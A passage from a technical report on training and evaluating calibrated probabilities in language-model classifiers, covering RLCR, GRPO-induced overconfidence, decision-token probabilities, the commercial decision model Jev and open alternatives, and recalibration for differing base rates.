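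The table compares RLCR with training on correctness alone, and with adding a second language model fine-tuned to predict whether the first model's answers are right.

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Six other datasets: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, plus a second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
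| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR clearly corrects the overall level of confidence but is less good at telling which answers are wrong. Its Brier score on HotpotQA is 0.21, while always stating 62% confidence would give 0.235. The second model did almost as well as RLCR on HotpotQA, and when the researchers trained on maths problems instead, it separated right from wrong answers better than RLCR (AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67).

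The RLCR model also writes a short analysis of its uncertainty before stating a number, but most of the improvement in calibration comes from the reward. Without the analysis, the calibration error on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09, and the average response shrank from 249 tokens to 113. Asking the correctness-trained model for the same analysis reduced its error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

### Overconfidence from the training algorithm

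Reinforcement learning can produce badly calibrated probabilities even when the reward includes a proper scoring rule. The most common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), takes each response's reward, subtracts the average reward for its group of responses, and divides by the group's standard deviation. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) shows that the division causes overconfidence when the outcome is partly random.

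For example, suppose an event has a probability of 0.7, and the two responses in a group state 0.7 and 0.9. Under log loss, the 0.9 does better by 0.25 if the event happens and worse by 1.10 if it doesn't, so on average it does worse by 0.15. But dividing by the group's standard deviation makes the two gaps the same size. The 0.9 then does better on average, because it scores higher 70% of the time.

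Bereket and Leskovec simulated 10,000 yes-or-no questions in 20 categories with known probabilities. When trained with the division, the model learned to give every category either the lowest or the highest probability available, and its calibration error was 0.239, compared with 0.002 without the division. Accuracy was 75% both times, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem. Results were similar when Qwen3-4B predicted the outcomes of real gene experiments, with a calibration error of 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. Leaving out the division has no drawback, and several of the later projects described below leave it out.

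### From one number to a distribution

RLCR gives a confidence in one answer, but a classifier needs a probability for every option. Wang, Ma and Liu (2025), in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, ask the model to list all plausible answers with probabilities that sum to one. For open-ended questions, they add a "None of the above" option to cover answers the model can't list. The answer with the highest probability counts as the model's answer. The reward is the same as in RLCR, except that a response whose probabilities don't sum to one gets −1.

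They trained three models in this way and compared them with the same models trained to state a single number. The multiple-choice questions came from two medical benchmarks and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions. The open questions came from HotpotQA and a set of clinical cases. Each cell gives accuracy and calibration error:

| Model | Multiple choice, one number | Multiple choice, distribution | Open questions, one number | Open questions, distribution |
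|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 37.9%, 0.308 | 37.5%, 0.290 | 27.5%, 0.299 | 28.6%, 0.094 |
| Qwen3-4B | 56.9%, 0.318 | 57.1%, 0.180 | 33.4%, 0.254 | 33.8%, 0.093 |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.9%, 0.276 | 52.5%, 0.152 | 34.3%, 0.232 | 33.0%, 0.078 |

Much of the benefit comes from the format. When prompted for a distribution, the untrained Qwen3-4B had a calibration error of 0.202 on the multiple-choice questions, lower than the 0.318 it had after being trained to state one number. The format suits maths less well, since step-by-step calculation rarely yields several plausible results. On olympiad problems, asking the untrained Qwen3-4B for a distribution instead of one number lowered its accuracy from 73.4% to 67.0%, though accuracy recovered with training.

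However, the reward scores only the probability of the top answer. If a model gives "technical" 0.7, it gets the same reward whether it gives the other 0.3 to billing or to sales. Nothing trains the model to make that split accurately, which matters if software also acts on the second option.

*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) presents Multi-Answer RLCR, which has the model list K different answers with a confidence for each and scores all of them. The reward is the number of right answers in the list minus the average Brier penalty over all K. For a classifier with three options and K = 3, the list always contains the right answer, so the first term is constant. The reward then varies only with the second term, which is the ordinary Brier score of the whole choice distribution divided by three.

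Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to give three answers on each of three tasks. DDXPlus asks for the diagnoses that fit a patient's symptoms, and several can be right. The HotpotQA questions again lack some of the necessary paragraphs. MBPP consists of short programming problems. The comparison is with RLCR for a single answer, and the figures are for the top answer:

| Task | Accuracy, single | Accuracy, three answers | Calibration error, single | Calibration error, three answers |
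|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDXPlus | 55% | 43% | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| HotpotQA | 17% | 19% | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| MBPP | 27% | 48% | 0.53 | 0.37 |

On DDXPlus, the three answers included 0.77 correct diagnoses on average, compared with 0.65 for three separate responses from the single-answer model. They also took 510 tokens instead of 1,378, but the top diagnosis was correct less often.

The failure on HotpotQA is more instructive. The right answer was among the three less than 30% of the time, so the three confidences should usually have added up to much less than one. The model strongly tended to make them add up to one, and training didn't change this, even though lower numbers would have earned a higher reward. A classifier has the same problem if its options may not include the right one, but not if they cover every possibility, which the developer can ensure by adding "none of these".

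### Before or after the reasoning

A reasoning model can state its confidence before it starts, as the chance that it will solve the problem, or after it has answered, as the chance that this particular answer is correct. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trains both with a squared-error penalty. If a model solves a maths problem in six of eight attempts, the target for the confidence stated beforehand is 0.75 in every attempt. The target for the confidence stated afterwards is 1 in the six successful attempts and 0 in the other two.

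The early confidence was hard to train because the model stated much the same number in every attempt at a problem. The rewards for it therefore barely differed, and the other rewards outweighed them. Finlay and colleagues responded by training the early confidence alone for the first 400 of 500 steps with their 7-billion-parameter model, and for the first 100 of 500 with a 30-billion-parameter one.

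With CALIBER, the smaller model's final confidence had a calibration error of 0.028 on maths problems, compared with 0.092 for RLCR and 0.059 for the best alternative. Its accuracy was 78.0%, about one point lower than with training on correctness alone. For the larger model, the errors of CALIBER, RLCR and two other methods were all between 0.022 and 0.029. These differences mean little, especially since the researchers used the same test problems to choose which version of each model to report. One of the four methods had an AUROC of 0.508, which means the model trained with it had learned to state roughly its average accuracy every time.

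Swapping the two targets tests the idea better. On the maths problems, the swap made the larger model's result worse (0.087 against 0.022) but not the smaller one's. On each of three other datasets, it increased both models' calibration error. Matching the target to what the model has seen so far therefore seems to help, though the model revises its confidence only a little. On those three datasets, the smaller model's confidence rose by an average of 5.0 percentage points during responses that ended in a right answer and fell by 3.6 points during those that ended in a wrong one. *RL-ARC* (2026) takes a related approach, combining confidence stated during the reasoning with confidence in the final answer.

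### Mixing difficulty with correctness

Reinforcement learning can reward only the numbers that a model states. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that three untrained models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses, though many answers were wrong.

They prove that the reward, like ConfTuner's loss, gives almost no gradient to numbers that the model rarely states. Suppose an answer has a 50% chance of being right, and the model states 0.95 in 99% of its responses and 0.5 in the remaining 1%. The gradient towards 0.5 is then 0.002. If the model stated the two numbers equally often, the gradient would be 0.051, about 25 times as large.

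To address this, they add a stage of supervised training before the reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses to each question and give each response a confidence target halfway between the question's success rate and that response's correctness (0 or 1). If 35 of the 50 are right, the right ones get (0.7 + 1)/2 = 0.85 and the wrong ones get (0.7 + 0)/2 = 0.35. The average target is still 0.7, so a model that predicts confidence from the question alone will learn the success rate. The targets also have about 27% of the variance of plain 0 and 1 labels.

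The mixture is a compromise for a model that can recognize its mistakes. An obviously wrong response should get a confidence near 0, but its target here is 0.35. The later reinforcement learning can correct this.

Even after mixing, 61% of the targets were exactly 0 or 1, because the model solved many questions every time or never. Training on them directly would have taught the model to habitually state 0 or 1 instead of 0.95. The researchers therefore selected equal numbers of responses for each target value. This distorts the proportions in the data, as an unrepresentative labelled subset does, and means the method no longer meets the conditions of their proof. They report, however, that calibration hardly suffered. They trained the confidence on all responses but the reasoning only on correct ones, so that the model wouldn't learn to imitate its errors.

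The table gives averages for Qwen3-8B on eight sets of maths questions and eight sets of other questions.

| Training | Maths: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Other: calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 0.344 | 0.72 | 0.469 | 0.66 |
| Supervised stage only | 58.5% | 0.142 | 0.80 | 0.255 | 0.61 |
| RLCR only | 65.3% | 0.145 | 0.82 | 0.312 | 0.69 |
| Both | 67.2% | 0.086 | 0.86 | 0.182 | 0.71 |

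The supervised stage also reduced the calibration error of four other reinforcement learning methods. On its own, it calibrated the model about as well as RLCR on maths and better elsewhere, but RLCR better separated right answers from wrong ones. Some of the overconfidence that the supervised stage corrected may come from GRPO itself, since the paper describes the version that divides by the standard deviation.

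### The probability of the decision token

All these methods have the model write its confidence as text, which is slow. A developer might prefer to let the model reason and then read the probability of the token that states its decision. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou et al., 2026), a study done largely at Amazon, argues that this probability is nearly useless as a measure of confidence after reasoning, because the decision token only repeats a conclusion the reasoning has already reached.

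Researchers sampled 64 responses per question from three untrained Qwen3 models. For every model and dataset, the decision token had a probability above 0.99 in at least 94.6% of responses. When they replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning from another example that led to a different answer, the decision changed in 92% to 100% of cases, and the model was nearly as certain of the new answer as of the old one.

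The swap is convincing evidence that the decision follows the written text. The uncertainty is about which conclusion the reasoning will reach. If 70% of a model's responses to a message argue for "technical" and the rest for "billing", each ending with near certainty in its answer, then the model's overall probability for "technical" is about 0.7, but this can't be read from any single response. The objection doesn't apply to a confidence that the model states separately, as in RLCR, or to a classifier that answers without reasoning.

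Yaldiz and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can't fix the miscalibration because there are no well-calibrated responses to reinforce. A reward for correctness alone wouldn't favor such responses anyway. Their method keeps the correctness reward for the reasoning and trains the decision token with cross-entropy. The target puts all the probability on the decision if it is right and spreads the probability evenly over the options if it is wrong. The even spread avoids pushing the model towards a decision that contradicts its reasoning.

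They trained on 500 examples from CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday multiple-choice questions, and separately on 500 from OpenAI's content moderation data. OpenBookQA and XSTest are related datasets that they used only for testing. The results for Qwen3-8B are accuracy and calibration error:

| Dataset | Supervised, hard labels | Correctness reward | Correctness reward and decision-token loss |
|---|---|---|---|
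| CommonsenseQA | 81.3%, 0.060 | 83.8%, 0.148 | 82.4%, 0.106 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 88.1%, 0.039 | 88.8%, 0.107 | 88.5%, 0.071 |
| OpenBookQA | 91.8%, 0.043 | 94.4%, 0.049 | 95.6%, 0.018 |
| XSTest | 86.8%, 0.068 | 86.2%, 0.135 | 88.7%, 0.064 |

The new loss roughly preserved the accuracy gained through reasoning and removed between a quarter and two thirds of the calibration error. But on the two datasets used for training, plain supervised learning without reasoning gave better calibration at all three model sizes.

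One reason is that the decision-token loss isn't a proper scoring rule. Suppose a model choosing between two options is right 70% of the time. The target for the chosen option is 1 when the choice is right and 0.5 when it is wrong, which averages 0.85, so a model that minimizes this loss will be overconfident by 15 points. On the moderation data, where 88.5% of decisions are right, the same calculation gives an overconfidence of about 6 points, and the measured calibration error is 7.

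### When the distribution is already known

If a developer knows the true distribution and the classifier doesn't need to reason, supervised training with KL divergence takes less compute and is far less noisy than reinforcement learning. In the example here, a yes-or-no question has a true probability of 0.7, and the model's probability is 0.8 on average. In the reinforcement learning rows, the model outputs 0.7 half the time and 0.9 the other half, and the reward is the negative Brier score. Noise is the variance of the gradient divided by the square of its average.

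| Training signal | Noise |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, one response per hard label | 210 |
| Reinforcement learning, very many responses per hard label | 21 |
| Supervised log loss on a hard label | 21 |
| KL divergence from the known distribution | 0 |

Sampling more responses removes the noise from the model's own choice of number, but the noise in the label remains. Generating the responses also takes a lot of compute. With groups of eight and RLCR's average of 249 tokens per response, the model generates about 2,000 tokens for each training question, whereas a classifier only has to process the question.

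The most direct experimental comparison seems to point the other way. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained models to predict what share of judges would prefer one of two texts. They spent 50,000 judgments in two ways. Supervised training used 5,000 pairs of texts with ten judgments each, and reinforcement learning with a Brier reward used 50,000 pairs with one judgment each. Reinforcement learning gave a lower mean squared error against the judges' shares, at 0.076 against 0.097 for Gemma-2-9B and 0.089 against 0.114 for Qwen2.5-7B. (The judges were a language model playing different characters, so the shares aren't human ones.)

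But the reinforcement learning runs had ten times as many different texts, which is the paper's explanation. The supervised runs also trained the model to write the share as text, rather than using KL divergence between the two options. The loss on that text treats 0.1 and 0.6 as equally wrong when the target is 0.7. A fairer comparison would have been a classifier trained with ordinary log loss on the same 50,000 single judgments, but the study didn't include one. For Gemma, just rescaling the untrained model's scores gave an error of 0.084, better than the supervised training.

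Bereket and Leskovec raise a different objection, that fixed target probabilities limit how precise the model can become. If a target of 0.7 is an average over patients who differ in ways the model could discover by reasoning, training on outcomes can lead it to give some patients 0.9 and others 0.5, while training on the fixed target pushes every prediction toward 0.7. The objection doesn't apply to the probability of drawing a red ball from an urn with seven red balls out of ten, because reasoning can't improve on 0.7.

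## One general model calibrated in advance for any question

To get calibrated probabilities with the methods described so far, a developer has to collect data and train a model. TypeSafe AI offers to do this once for all its customers, who write a question in plain language, list the allowed answers and get probabilities from its model, Jev. For a narrow, well-defined problem, Raschka doesn't expect Jev to beat a special-purpose classifier on quality, speed or cost, but customers who use Jev don't have to build one.

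Almeida, TypeSafe's founder, argues that software can't take over a task if the model gets it right 95% of the time but gives no sign of when it's wrong. Chat models are trained to write replies that people prefer or that a program can verify, and neither goal rewards honest probabilities. TypeSafe instead uses a method it calls Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions (RLCD), which is meant to produce "epistemically honest probabilities". Almeida's claim that Jev "can't hallucinate" is true only in the sense that Jev can't return an answer outside the caller's list. It can still give a high probability to a wrong answer on the list.

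### Three types of question

A request to Jev contains a state, which is the text or data to assess, and any number of questions about it. TypeSafe AI offers three types:

| Type | Example for the message about the Stripe account | What Jev returns |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | Which team should handle this? | the chosen option, a probability for each option, a confidence |
| Score | How urgent is this, from 1 to 3? | a score, a probability for each level, a confidence |
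| Noul | Is the customer losing sales? | one number from 0 to 1 |

Roitman describes the score in models of this kind as the average of the levels, weighted by their probabilities. If urgency levels 1, 2 and 3 get 8%, 20% and 72%, the score is 2.64. Roitman also reports that version 1.14, released in October 2026, added a fourth type, which locates things in images.

A Noul answer has no separate confidence. One number gives the whole distribution for a yes-or-no question, but it can't distinguish the fair coin from the Madrid kiosk. The omission fits Hume's view that Jev calculates its confidence from the probabilities.

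TypeSafe advises customers to ask narrow questions that a knowledgeable person could answer in seconds, and to combine the answers in their own code. Combining calibrated answers still takes care. If Jev gives 0.84 for "technical" and 0.80 for "urgent", the probability that both are true can be anywhere from 0.64 to 0.80. Multiplying the two gives 0.67, which is right only if urgency and topic are independent.

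### What TypeSafe has and hasn't published

TypeSafe has published the name and aim of its training method, the price ($0.042 per million input tokens, with free output) and response times of 70 to 500 milliseconds. It hasn't published the architecture, the training data or the reward, according to *Typed Decision Models* (2026), an audit of the early evidence. *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026) adds the loss and the format of the training examples to the list of unknowns. Roitman does write that TypeSafe has disclosed proper scoring rules as the training signal, but the other two papers contradict this, so it is safer to treat it as a plausible guess. (RLCR, despite the similar name, is a published method from a different group.)

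TypeSafe doesn't report results on public benchmarks either. It compares Jev's answers in sample workflows with the average answer of two leading language models. Agreement with that average is useful evidence that Jev can replace a slower model, but not that Jev is calibrated. Where both reference models are wrong, a correct answer would lower Jev's score.

### Inferring the architecture from outside

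Hume made 10,000 calls to Jev to test how response times changed with input length and what happened when the questions were reordered. From the results and TypeSafe's documentation, Hume inferred a design in which the backbone reads the state once and stores its intermediate results. In this design, each question forms a separate branch that can read the stored state and its own text, but not the other questions. The options within a branch influence one another, and a small readout turns the branch's final representation into a distribution.

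Sharing the state saves a lot of computation. Suppose a customer asks 50 40-token questions about a 2,000-token incident report. Separate requests would process 50 × 2,040 = 102,000 tokens, while the shared design processes 2,000 + 50 × 40 = 4,000. Because the questions are isolated from each other, adding one doesn't change the answers to the others, as TypeSafe promises in its documentation.

Hume considers the shared computation and the direct readout well supported but is least sure that the backbone is sparse, meaning that it uses only some of its weights for each token. Jev's price gives a rough check. *LLM-as-Jev* (Li and Wagle, 2026) notes that providers charge $0.20 per million input tokens for a dense model with 16 billion parameters, and the same for a sparse one that uses 22 billion per token. At those rates, Jev's $0.042 would pay for roughly three to five billion parameters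 per token. A sparse model could be many times larger in total, which would fit TypeSafe's statement that Jev is "neither small nor an LLM". But Almeida concedes that the company can't prove the price isn't subsidized, and if it is, the estimate is too low.

### Inferring the loss

Response times reveal nothing about the loss. Di Zhang reads RLCD as reward modelling extended from pairs to lists, with a Brier term added. A reward model learns to score answers from people's preferences between two of them. In the usual version, known as Bradley-Terry, the probability that people prefer answer a to answer b is exp(r_a) / (exp(r_a) + exp(r_b)), where r is the score. The Plackett-Luce model extends this to a ranking π of K answers, with π(1) the best:

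P(π) = ∏_{i=1…K} [ exp(r_π(i)) / Σ_{j=i…K} exp(r_π(j)) ]

The formula builds a ranking by picking the best answer from the whole list, then the best of the rest, and so on. With scores of 4.00 for technical, 2.34 for billing and −2.73 for sales, technical comes first with probability 0.84. Billing then ranks above sales with probability 0.99, so the whole ranking has a probability of 0.83.

The first factor in the product is the softmax that every classifier in this report uses. If the training data give only the right answer and don't rank the others, it is the only factor, and its negative logarithm is the ordinary log loss. On this reading, RLCD would be standard classifier training plus a Brier penalty. The log loss and the Brier penalty are both strictly proper, so their sum is too. The true probabilities therefore remain the optimum, and the Brier term only changes how much different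 mistakes count.

This would explain the calibrated probabilities without any undisclosed technique. It would also make "reinforcement learning" a loose name for the training, because a model that outputs the whole distribution can be trained directly on the gradient of this loss. But models trained with quite different losses can return the same probabilities, so this explanation is hard to test from the outputs alone. The source of the rankings also matters because, as Roitman points out, a reward model's scores express preference, which isn't the same as the probability that an answer is correct.

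Zhang's reading is compatible with Hume's only if each option's score depends on the other options. If the scores for technical and billing each depended only on their own option, adding a fourth team could never change the ratio between their probabilities. But adding a "payment integrations" team should change that ratio, because it should take far more probability from one of them than from the other.

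### Open models trained with reinforcement learning

Several developers have built open models of this kind. *Hidden Risks of Jev* describes Eve-RLCD, which starts from Qwen3-0.6B. The model first learns from labelled examples to pick the right answer. A second stage uses REINFORCE on separate data to calibrate its probabilities. REINFORCE is a basic algorithm that makes sampled outputs more likely in proportion to their reward.

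Laya has 421 million parameters and a backbone that reads text in both directions. According to *Type-Safe Decision Frameworks for Agentic 5G Control* (2026), its developer trained it by reinforcement learning with strictly proper scoring rules, and it has a separate output for whether to act on the answer or escalate. Roitman says the rewards are the Brier score for yes-or-no questions and choices, and the ranked probability score for questions about a level. The ranked probability score sums the squared differences between the predicted and actual cumulative distributions. If the right level is 5, a model that is certain of 4 loses 1 point and a model certain of 1 loses 4, while both lose 2 under the Brier score. The ranked probability score therefore accounts for the order of the levels, which log loss can't do, and still rewards honest probabilities.

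Roitman calls OpenJev-RLCD, a version of Qwen3-1.7B, the first fully reproducible implementation of RLCD, but the same guide undermines this claim by describing the training in two conflicting ways. The text describes supervised training followed by temperature scaling, which divides all the scores by one fitted number, while the code sketch shows reinforcement learning with Brier rewards. If the text is right, the project uses no reinforcement learning. The labels come from a model, which writes a rationale before the software reads its probabilities for the options.

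### Perplexity's Decider

The AI search company Perplexity has said more about how its rival model works than TypeSafe has about its own. Leiphone's *黄仁勋「每天都在用」的 Perplexity 开始重构 Attention，把「判断」做成了一个独立模型*, a Chinese news report from November 2026, gives the company's account of Decider v1.3. The larger version starts from Qwen3.8-27B. Perplexity kept only the output-layer rows for the option labels (A, B, C and so on) and trained them as a decision head. The head reads the representation at a special marker token in each question.

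Perplexity converted hundreds of public datasets into one format of state, question, options and target, where the target can be a single right answer or a full distribution. The company first trained all the weights on general data, leaving out the training portions of public benchmarks, and then added specialized tasks with LoRA. It repeated the text training with three random seeds and averaged the resulting weights.

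Decider isolates its questions less strictly than Hume thinks Jev does. Each question can read only the state and itself, but the state can read all the questions, so one question can influence another indirectly. Perplexity also tested and rejected a version in which the state reads only itself. That version would have let the software reuse the stored state for later requests, but the backbone would have had to process the text without the questions to indicate what was relevant.

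Perplexity reports an accuracy of 91.6% on 63 classification tasks. It also changed the order and names of the options in 372 multiple-choice questions. Decider's answer changed on one question (0.27%), while Jev 1.14's changed on 10 to 18 (2.69% to 4.84%). Decider gave identical outputs for identical inputs, but *Typed Decision Models* cites a test in which 4 of Jev's 510 labels changed on an exact repeat. This kind of stability is valuable in software, but a perfectly stable model can still be badly calibrated.

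### A published recipe with a teacher

Geuter, Cheng and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Releasing the Inner Jev*, give a complete recipe. They put lettered options in the prompt and read the model's scores for the letters. They then train LoRA and a small correction to those scores, minimizing cross-entropy against a target distribution. The three runs for each model differ only in their random seed, and the released model averages their weights. The training set has 261,561 questions:

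| Part | Questions | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Public classification tasks and custom questions | 163,732 | half recorded label, half teacher |
| Four datasets with human votes | 9,168 | half vote shares, half teacher |
| Questions written by language models | 60,219 | teacher |
| Questions generated by code | 28,442 | exact answer or exact probabilities |

The teacher is Qwen3.8-27B. It reasons before each answer, and its target is the average of two answers. It influences the targets for all but the 11% of questions generated by code, and supplies 56% of the target probability over the whole set. Suppose the true distribution for a message is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the teacher gives (0.9, 0.05, 0.05). If the recorded labels follow the true distribution, the mixed target averages (0.8, 0.125, 0.075). The student then inherits half of the teacher's error, compared with all of it on questions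 written by language models.

The researchers tested the resulting model on OpenDecisions, their own set of 2,352 questions. Its Capability score, out of 100, averages accuracy (corrected for guessing) and calibration. They also used seven public datasets, and the last column gives the average calibration error on six of them. For all the open models, including the untrained ones, they rescaled the output scores using temperatures fitted on other labelled data.

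| Model | Capability on OpenDecisions | Accuracy on seven public datasets | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 80.1 | 88.0% | 0.066 |
| Gemma 4 31B, untrained | 79.6 | 88.4% | 0.077 |
| Gemma 4 31B, trained | 89.0 | 88.2% | 0.062 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, untrained | 79.0 | 88.3% | 0.052 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, trained | 86.8 | 89.4% | 0.064 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, untrained | 63.6 | 76.8% | 0.094 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, trained | 79.3 | 85.0% | 0.071 |

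On OpenDecisions, where Decider v1.3 scored 85.1, training put both large models well ahead of Jev. On the public datasets, training made little difference to the large models, and Qwen3.6-27B's calibration got slightly worse. The OpenDecisions gains are probably due in large part to the test's similarity to the training data. The same code generated questions for both, with different random seeds, and the teacher was one of three models that confirmed the labels for three quarters of the test. Geuter and colleagues disclose this, and say they also used OpenDecisions to choose some training settings. The small model's gains are more convincing because they carried over to the public datasets. On six benchmarks of general knowledge and reasoning, Jev still scored higher than the trained Gemma, 92.9% to 89.5%.

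In experiments with an earlier version of the recipe, training only a head on a frozen Gemma gave a Capability score of 78.9, no better than the untrained model. Training LoRA and leaving the original letter scores alone gave 84.9, about the same as training both the head and LoRA. So for this kind of model, improving the representation matters much more than improving the readout.

Replacing every target distribution with its most likely answer changed the score by only −0.2, with a margin of error of 2.1. Majority labels did clear harm in the experiments on human votes, but OpenDecisions rarely tests for distributions. Only 129 of its questions have known answer probabilities, and nearly all the others have one agreed answer. Fitting temperatures after training also removes the general overconfidence that hard targets cause. The result shows only that distributions aren't needed to do well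 on this test.

The released software harms calibration by moving every yes-or-no probability between 0.2 and 0.8 to 0.199 or 0.801, whichever is nearer. This is presumably because the scorer of JevBench, the public leaderboard for these models, treats probabilities near the middle as abstentions. If a model gives a fair coin a 0.51 chance of landing heads, the user sees 0.801. Anyone who wants to act on the probabilities should remove this step.

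### An untrained model gets 188 out of 231

Li and Wagle ask whether an ordinary language model needs any of this training. They number the options in the prompt, begin the model's reply with "Best answer: [" and read the probability of each possible continuation, such as "2]". The closing bracket distinguishes option 1 from option 12, so the method works for any number of options. They sum the log probabilities of each continuation's tokens, then apply a softmax over the totals.

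With no training or temperature scaling, Qwen3.5-4B answered 188 of JevBench's 231 public questions correctly (81.4%), with a calibration error of 0.057. Reflex, a fine-tuned version of the same model, scored 79.7% with a calibration error of 0.070. LLM2Jev, another open project, prompts the untrained model separately for each option and scores 76.2%, which supports Hume's guess that letting the options interact helps.

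This seriously challenges the idea that a decision model needs a special architecture or training method, but it doesn't show that an untrained 4B model equals Jev. Jev's official score on the same questions is 86.6%, or 200 correct. With 231 questions, each of these percentages has a standard error of two to three points. Even a perfectly calibrated model would typically have a calibration error of a few hundredths on so few questions, so 0.057 and 0.070 are hardly different.

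The public questions may also inflate every system's score. JevBench has 308 unpublished questions, on which guessing gets about 29%. SemIf, which reads option letters from the same untrained model, scored 81.0% on the public questions and 26.3% on the unpublished ones, while Jev fell from 86.6% to 36.7%.

Not all models are well calibrated without training, either. The smaller Qwen3-0.6B had a calibration error of 0.278. Geuter and colleagues found Gemma 4 31B so overconfident that the best temperature for choice questions was 6.0, which turns a raw probability of 99.8% between two options into 74%. Rescaling alone, which required labelled data, raised Gemma's Capability score from 72.9 to 79.6. An untrained model can therefore match Jev's accuracy, but only some models give usable raw probabilities. AnyJev, another open system, corrects some of the distortion without labels. According to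 *Type-Safe Decision Frameworks for Agentic 5G Control*, it averages the answers over several orders of the options and divides out the model's preference for certain options regardless of the input.

Reasoning helped more than any training did. When Li and Wagle let the untrained 4B model reason for up to 4,096 tokens before they read its answer, it got 94.8% of the public questions right. They estimate the cost at $450 per million decisions, compared with $30 without reasoning and $27 for Jev.

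### What fine-tuning added

Li and Wagle then fine-tuned both Qwen models on public datasets with human labels and no teacher. The "routing" set in the table has 95,461 examples, and about half are messages to sort by purpose. The "mixed" set has only 12,000 examples, but they include logic problems, commonsense questions and long documents. Banking77 is a test with 77 kinds of bank query.

| Model and training | JevBench accuracy | JevBench calibration error | Banking77 accuracy |
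|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, untrained | 81.4% | 0.057 | 69.0% |
| 4B, routing set, all weights | 74.9% | 0.134 | 76.7% |
| 4B, mixed set, all weights | 80.1% | 0.070 | 75.2% |
| 4B, mixed set, LoRA | 84.0% | 0.050 | 75.4% |
| 0.6B, untrained | 56.7% | 0.278 | 22.2% |
| 0.6B, mixed set, all weights | 58.0% | 0.118 | 60.5% |

Training reliably improved performance on the kind of task it covered. Both models got better at sorting bank queries, and the small one improved a lot. On JevBench, the best 4B version correctly answered 13 questions that the untrained model got wrong, but missed 7 that the untrained model got right. Chance would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in four.

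The routing set shows how training can damage a general model's calibration. It contained no yes-or-no questions, and "none of these" was the right answer in only 250 examples. After training, the model answered "yes" to 49 of JevBench's 74 yes-or-no questions, up from 36, although "yes" was correct for only 35. The average probability it gave to options like "none of these" fell from 0.056 to 0.010, and its average confidence in wrong answers rose from 0.60 to 0.73. The loss on held-out examples of the training tasks kept falling, so a developer who watched only that loss would have missed the problem. The main risk in promising calibration on any question is that training with a proper loss can teach a model nothing about kinds of question missing from the training data.

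### The KL anchor

Fine-tuning with log loss over the options has a side effect. The loss depends only on how the model divides probability among valid continuations, so it puts no limit on what happens to all the other tokens, or to the text before and after the answer. Li and Wagle therefore add a penalty for moving away from the original model:

L = −ln q(y) + λ (L_mass + L_out + L_pos)

Each of the three added terms is a KL divergence of the new model from the original, so its target is the original model's behaviour rather than the true distribution of answers. L_mass compares the total probability the two models give to valid continuations. L_out compares how they divide the remaining probability among invalid tokens. L_pos compares their full next-token distributions at the start of the reply and just after the closing bracket.

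The anchor lets the model change how it splits probability among the valid options. Suppose the original model gives these options a total probability of 0.95, split 84 to 16 between technical and billing. If training lowers the total to 0.80, L_mass rises to 0.094. If training changes the split to 60 to 40 but keeps the total at 0.95, neither L_mass nor L_out changes.

After training of all its weights, the 4B model was almost as accurate on JevBench without the anchor (79.7%) as with it (80.1%). But when the unanchored model wrote its answer as text, it kept writing after the closing bracket on 69 of the 231 questions. The unanchored 0.6B model kept writing until it hit the length limit on 176, and it also failed to stop more often in ordinary chat. With λ = 1, the 4B model always stopped after the bracket and the 0.6B model hit the limit only once. Even with LoRA, the unanchored 0.6B model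 hit the limit on 108 questions.

The anchor mainly helps by letting one set of weights both classify and write. A developer who needs only the probabilities has less reason to use it, and it more than doubles training time. It may improve calibration a little. With the anchor, the 4B model's calibration error was 0.070 instead of 0.084 when all its weights were trained, and 0.050 instead of 0.070 with LoRA. However, each figure comes from a single training run and 231 questions, and the anchor doesn't directly constrain how the model divides probability between the options.

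## Recalibrating on the user's own labelled data

A general model gives practically the same probabilities to two companies that send it the same message and question, no matter how the supplier trains it. Molas therefore rejects the promise of calibration in advance. Molas argues from differences between companies' data in general, but the argument is strongest when the companies differ only in their base rates, meaning how common each answer is.

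Suppose half of company A's email is spam, but only a tenth of company B's is. Both define spam identically, and spam emails read the same at both companies, as do legitimate ones. The model is calibrated at A, so of every 1,000 emails it scores at 0.7 there, 700 are spam and 300 are legitimate. Company A receives one spam email for every legitimate one, while B receives one for every nine. For every 300 legitimate emails with this score, B therefore gets 700/9, or about 78, spam emails. The share of spam among B's emails with this score is 78/378, or about 0.21.

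### The odds formula

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. With π for the base rate, the calculation above is

new odds = old odds × [π_new / (1 − π_new)] / [π_old / (1 − π_old)]

A probability of 0.7 has odds of 2.33. Lowering the base rate from 50% to 10% multiplies the odds by 1/9, which gives 0.26, or a probability of 0.21. The factor is the same for every score, so a model that is calibrated at A is miscalibrated at B for every score strictly between 0 and 1. More training can't fix this if the input doesn't reveal which company sent the email. Near-certain answers barely change (0.9999 becomes 0.9991), but 0.9 becomes 0.5, so a rule that acts on every score above 0.8 would be wrong half the time on emails scored 0.9.

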